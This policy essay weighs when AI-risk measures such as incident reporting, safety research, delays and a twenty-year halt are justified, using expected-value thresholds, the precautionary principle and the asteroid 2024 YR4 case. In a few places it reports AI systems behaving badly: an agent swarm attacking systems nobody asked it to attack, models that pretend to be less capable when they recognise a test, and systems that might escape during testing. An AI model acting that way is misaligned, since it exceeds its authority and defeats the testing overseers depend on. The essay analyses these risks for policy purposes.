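In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk at 3%, which is enough to justify all four actions, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, which is enough to justify the first three. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million can reject them all. But a delay in 2027 removes risk only from the AI that companies would build around then. If a superforecaster thinks a tenth of the 0.38% risk comes before 2030, the risk in those years is about 1 in 2,600, which is too small to justify the delay.

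The greater an action's downsides, the more accurate the estimate behind it has to be. Reporting and research are worthwhile even if the experts' 3% is 100 times too high. The delay stops being worthwhile if the 3% is more than 15 times too high, and the halt if it is more than one and a half times too high. Engineers follow a similar rule. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that moving from everyday reliability to aviation reliability takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence. They want anyone who decides to deploy an advanced AI system to write down what they don't understand about it and whether that matters. It would be reasonable to ask the same of anyone who decides to halt AI development.

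The cost of the halt is probably the least certain number in the table. About 1.2 billion people will die in the next 20 years. If AGI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the halt would cost roughly another $150 trillion, and the smallest risk that justifies it would rise from 2% to about 5%. A halt that governments could lift would cost less. If they reviewed it after two years and usually found that the danger was not real, the typical cost would be $10 trillion, and a risk of around 0.2% would be enough to justify it. That estimate assumes an honest review, but an agency that exists to enforce a halt has reasons to keep finding danger. The research teams may also have scattered by the time of the review.

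Incident reporting can pay for itself even if AI poses no risk of extinction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If such an attack would cost $500 billion and has a 5% chance of happening, the expected loss is $25 billion, so reporting that costs $100 million only has to remove 0.4% of the risk to pay for itself.

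### The precautionary principle

Nobody has measured d for any of these actions. The precautionary principle is an attempt to decide without it. In the mild form that governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people would dispute that, and the threshold doesn't require certainty either. Stronger versions of the principle forbid an activity until its promoters show that it is safe.

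The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. A ban on a new medicine protects patients from its side effects but leaves their disease untreated. Sunstein proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes. When people cannot assign probabilities to the worst outcomes, they should lean towards the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as long as it doesn't cost too much or create a catastrophic risk of its own.

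In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson showed that the precautionary principle defeats itself if the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an activity. The same standard would forbid the remedy, because one can nearly always imagine a way for the remedy to end in catastrophe. Pascal's wager has a similar problem, because other gods are also possible.

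With AGI the second catastrophe takes little imagination. A halt in democratic countries might let a dictatorship build AGI first, and enforcing a worldwide halt might start a war. Manson's objection is fatal to a principle that ignores probabilities, but it does much less damage to one that counts them on both sides. Let h be the expected loss that the action itself causes, as a fraction of L. The smallest risk that justifies the action becomes

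(C/L + h) ÷ share removed.

If the twenty-year halt had a 2% chance of causing a war that killed half of humanity, h would be 1%, and the risk needed to justify the halt would double from 2% to 4%. Nobody has described a plausible way for incident reporting to cause a disaster, so its h is close to zero, and the principle most clearly supports measures like this, which are easy to justify without it.

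### Actions that suit several futures

Another approach is to look for robust actions, which do reasonably well whichever model of the future is right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the RAND Corporation published in April 2026, advises governments to treat forecasts of AGI as scenarios to prepare for rather than dates to optimise around. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. They pick scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding. This still requires a rough judgement of probability, because planners have to exclude scenarios such as an alien invasion, which would be consequential and demanding but is not plausible.

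RAND's list of robust investments includes technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking their progress and forums for international talks. These are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI comes soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs only if it comes late. The review also warns that people can defend any safety spending by pointing to a catastrophe that might otherwise happen.

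The next table gives the net benefit of the four actions under three models of the risk, using the same invented costs and shares as before.

| Action | Risk of 10% | Risk of 0.5% | Risk of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | +$1 trillion | +$50 billion | −$90 million |
| Safety research | +$10 trillion | +$490 billion | −$10 billion |
| Six-month delay | +$49 trillion | +$1.5 trillion | −$1 trillion |
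| Twenty-year halt | +$400 trillion | −$75 trillion | −$100 trillion |

Reporting and research gain a lot under two models and lose little under the third, so they are robust in RAND's sense. But someone who thinks the three models are equally likely and maximises expected value will choose the halt, which gains $75 trillion on average, compared with $16.5 trillion for the delay. Someone who minimises the worst expected loss will also choose the halt, because if the risk is 10%, it reduces the expected loss from $1,000 trillion to $600 trillion, including the cost of the halt itself. Choosing for robustness means giving extra weight to the mistake of taking expensive action that wasn't needed. That is a good reason to begin with cheap measures, but it can't show that they are enough.

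### Keeping options open

It can also be better to put off an expensive decision until more evidence arrives. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a planned AI system is uncontrollable, in which case releasing it causes a loss of 1,000. Cancelling it costs 30. Releasing it has an expected cost of 50, so if the company has to choose today, it should cancel. But if a year of tests costs 2 and shows for certain whether the system is dangerous, the expected cost of testing first is 3.5, which is 2 for the tests plus a 5% chance of paying 30 to cancel.

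Waiting loses its advantage if the tests are poor. If a dangerous system has a 10% chance of escaping during testing, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 8.4. If the tests also miss half of the dangerous systems, it rises to about 30.2, and cancelling at once is slightly better.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that present safety tests can miss dangers and that running them can itself be dangerous. No finite set of tests covers every situation a system will meet, and users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A system that recognises a test can pretend to be less capable than it is. A company also has to run a system internally before it can test it, which exposes the staff to it. Häggström calls the tests "strictly speaking, useless" because they depend on the honesty they are supposed to check. That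 goes too far, since a test that catches some dangerous systems is still worth having, but his criticism weakens the case for building first and deciding later.

Waiting for an answer also fails if nobody can act on it in time. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes political institutions as very slow to act. Governments can shorten this delay by deciding in advance what evidence would make them reconsider their policies. RAND suggests two triggers for reconsidering, which are AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own and AI automating more than half of AI research. The review expresses caution about automatic responses, because policy hardly changed when AI passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay hard for years.

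### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers faced a much easier version of this problem in 2025. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres wide that might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. An impact could have devastated a city or region but would not have threatened humanity. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) had agreed in advance to issue a warning for any object wider than about 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of impact. According to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), the probability was 1.2% on 27 January, reached 3.1% on 18 February and fell to 0.004% by 23 February.

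Astronomers responded to a 3% risk by taking more measurements. The day after the peak, observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the probability, and within days further observations ruled out almost every orbit that ended in a collision with Earth. A 4% chance of hitting the Moon remained until February 2026, when astronomers ruled it out using the James Webb Space Telescope, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* explains.

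ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall as the usual pattern. If the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 100 Earths long that includes Earth, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If better data shorten the line to 33 Earths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. Further data usually shorten the line to a stretch that misses Earth.

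Forecasters of AGI lack nearly all the advantages that astronomers had with the asteroid. Astronomers know the laws that govern an orbit, so further observations bring the probability of impact closer to zero or one, while more research on AI may leave the probability of catastrophe at 3% for years. Astronomers also had almost eight years before the possible impact. Observing the asteroid didn't add to the danger, whereas companies learn about advanced AI partly by building it. The asteroid case still shows that a 3% risk can be high enough to justify urgent study without justifying an evacuation.

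### What false alarms cost

If astronomers give an asteroid a 3% chance of impact, it should miss 97% of the time, so the false alarm over 2024 YR4 doesn't show that they made a mistake. That alarm took up little more than telescope time. A false alarm about AGI could do far more harm, starting with the benefits that people would lose during a delay. Bostrom measures these in years of life. Amodei gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

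Forecasters also lose credibility through false alarms. One who raises the alarm whenever the chance of disaster reaches 10% will give about nine false alarms for every real one. If each false alarm makes governments a tenth less likely to respond to the next alarm, nine of them reduce the chance of a response by about 60%. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) limits the damage by publishing its probabilities and asking for very little at first. An activist who announces that AGI will arrive in 2027 and demands a halt does neither, and so risks losing more credibility if the forecast is wrong.

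Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the state must justify limits on freedom. More intrusive limits need stronger justification. A duty to report accidents is a mild limit, similar to rules that airlines already follow. A ban on publishing research or owning powerful chips would need evidence that the affected people could examine for themselves. Such evidence can be hard to provide. The public version of METR's report on Anthropic, for example, omits some of the most important evidence.

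Finally, belief in imminent AGI can bring the danger closer. A government that believes AGI is near and will give its first owner a decisive advantage may conclude that it should slow down, or that it should build AGI first. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the belief creates competitive pressure to build it first. They trace the idea to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines. RAND makes the related point that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent. Its example is Moore's law, an observation about computer chips that became a target manufacturers felt they had to meet.

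If an alarming forecast raises the probability of early AGI even slightly, from 20% to 22%, and nothing else changes, the risk of catastrophe from early AGI rises by a tenth, which is ten times as much as the hypothetical research programme removes. But warnings can also lead to cooperation. Less than two weeks after the 2023 statement on extinction, the UN Secretary-General cited it in proposing steps towards global governance of AI. Nobody has measured whether warnings do more to hasten AGI or to encourage cooperation.

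### Risks imposed on everyone

The threshold depends only on total costs and benefits. Häggström thinks it also matters who bears them and who agreed to them. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing you and your two closest relatives. You would refuse. Häggström says the heads of AI companies are taking a risk with 8 billion people and have asked hardly any of them.

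He wants collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't propose giving everyone a veto, which would stop almost every large project. His demand seems fair, but it also applies to a halt, since patients who would die waiting for a cure haven't agreed to one. The need for democratic consent is therefore a reason to let the public decide, but it doesn't settle what the public should choose.

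Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because he finds calculations with such tiny probabilities too close to Pascal's wager. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the largest risk of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He puts his own at 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers.

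A limit on extinction risk has to cover all AI development together. If every new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A total limit of 2%, divided equally among those 35 models, would allow each one a risk of less than 0.06%. Häggström thinks the current risk is well into double-digit percentages and wants developers to prove that it is small before they release anything.

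Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. But neither side has a convincing estimate of the risk, so whichever side has to prove its case will lose. A reasonable compromise is to ask each side for the evidence it can provide. Only the AI companies can give outsiders access to their unreleased models, and doing so would burden them far less than a delay.

### The proposals of 2026

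In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They recommend resilience, meaning a society better able to absorb harm and recover from it, through measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences against cyberattacks. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few companies, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure. The resilience measures also help against ordinary accidents and crimes, so they are justified however unlikely AGI is. But nobody recovers from extinction, so resilience is enough on its own only if the remaining risk is too small to justify anything more. On the invented numbers, refusing a six-month delay is justified only if that risk is below 1 in 500.

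The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July ask for slightly more. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, because society "may need the option to buy time". Some signatories call for a slowdown in personal comments, but the joint statement does not. Suppose the tools cost $1 billion, and there is a one in ten chance that governments later use them for a delay that removes 5% of the risk. The tools then remove 0.5% of the risk on average, and are worth buying if the risk is above 1 in 50,000. That threshold is very low, which may help explain why people who disagree about timelines could sign the same letter.

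Amodei, who also signed, now wants the slowdown itself. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the dangers of AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that researchers could learn a great deal in an extra year or two from today's models, which can deceive and attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the plan would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that Amodei suggests letting the government block training or releases.

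The wait does less harm than an ordinary delay because customers could use the new model in the meantime. The risk needed to justify it is therefore probably below 1 in 500, though that depends on how much researchers can achieve in 60 days. Anthropic says that delaying work on its next model by at least six weeks helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). This is evidence that a short delay can be useful, but not that it makes extinction less likely. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which suggests that it is hard for one company to slow down alone.

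This wait concerns the next few years, so the relevant risk is the probability of early AGI multiplied by the chance that it ends in catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues put the probability of early AGI at about 50%, so for them a 0.4% chance of catastrophe would make the risk 1 in 500. For someone who accepts only Chappell's minimum of 1%, the chance of catastrophe would have to be 20% to reach the same risk. The forecasts of November 2026 therefore make a large difference to proposals like Amodei's but hardly any to incident reporting.

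David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs and that the makers of small custom models cannot. A $20 million compliance programme, for example, would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales, but all the revenue of one with $20 million. This is a strong argument for exempting small developers from most of the rules, though safety advocates reply that small models which anyone can download and modify are dangerous too. The cost argument has little bearing on whether the largest companies should have to wait.

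In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is also suspicious of Amodei's position but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, notes that Anthropic is winning it, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A company with a stake in the outcome can still be right about the risk, but that stake is a good reason to have someone else set the rules.

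Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes that companies can build it safely. He also objects to treating the risk as a matter of chance, since it depends on how people build AI. If he is right, careful development would remove much of the risk that a pause is meant to prevent.

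Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the opposite conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want a treaty that stops its development worldwide, with international monitoring of advanced chips and military enforcement as a last resort. Their estimate of the risk would justify almost any sacrifice, but a government could support a halt with a much lower one. On the invented numbers, a halt that removes half of the risk is worthwhile if the risk is 2%, or 4% when the possible war is included. If other countries cheated and the treaty removed only a tenth of the risk, at the same cost and with the same danger of war, the risk would have to be 20% to justify it. A government that put the risk at 10% could reasonably decide whether to sign based on whether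 it expected other countries to comply.
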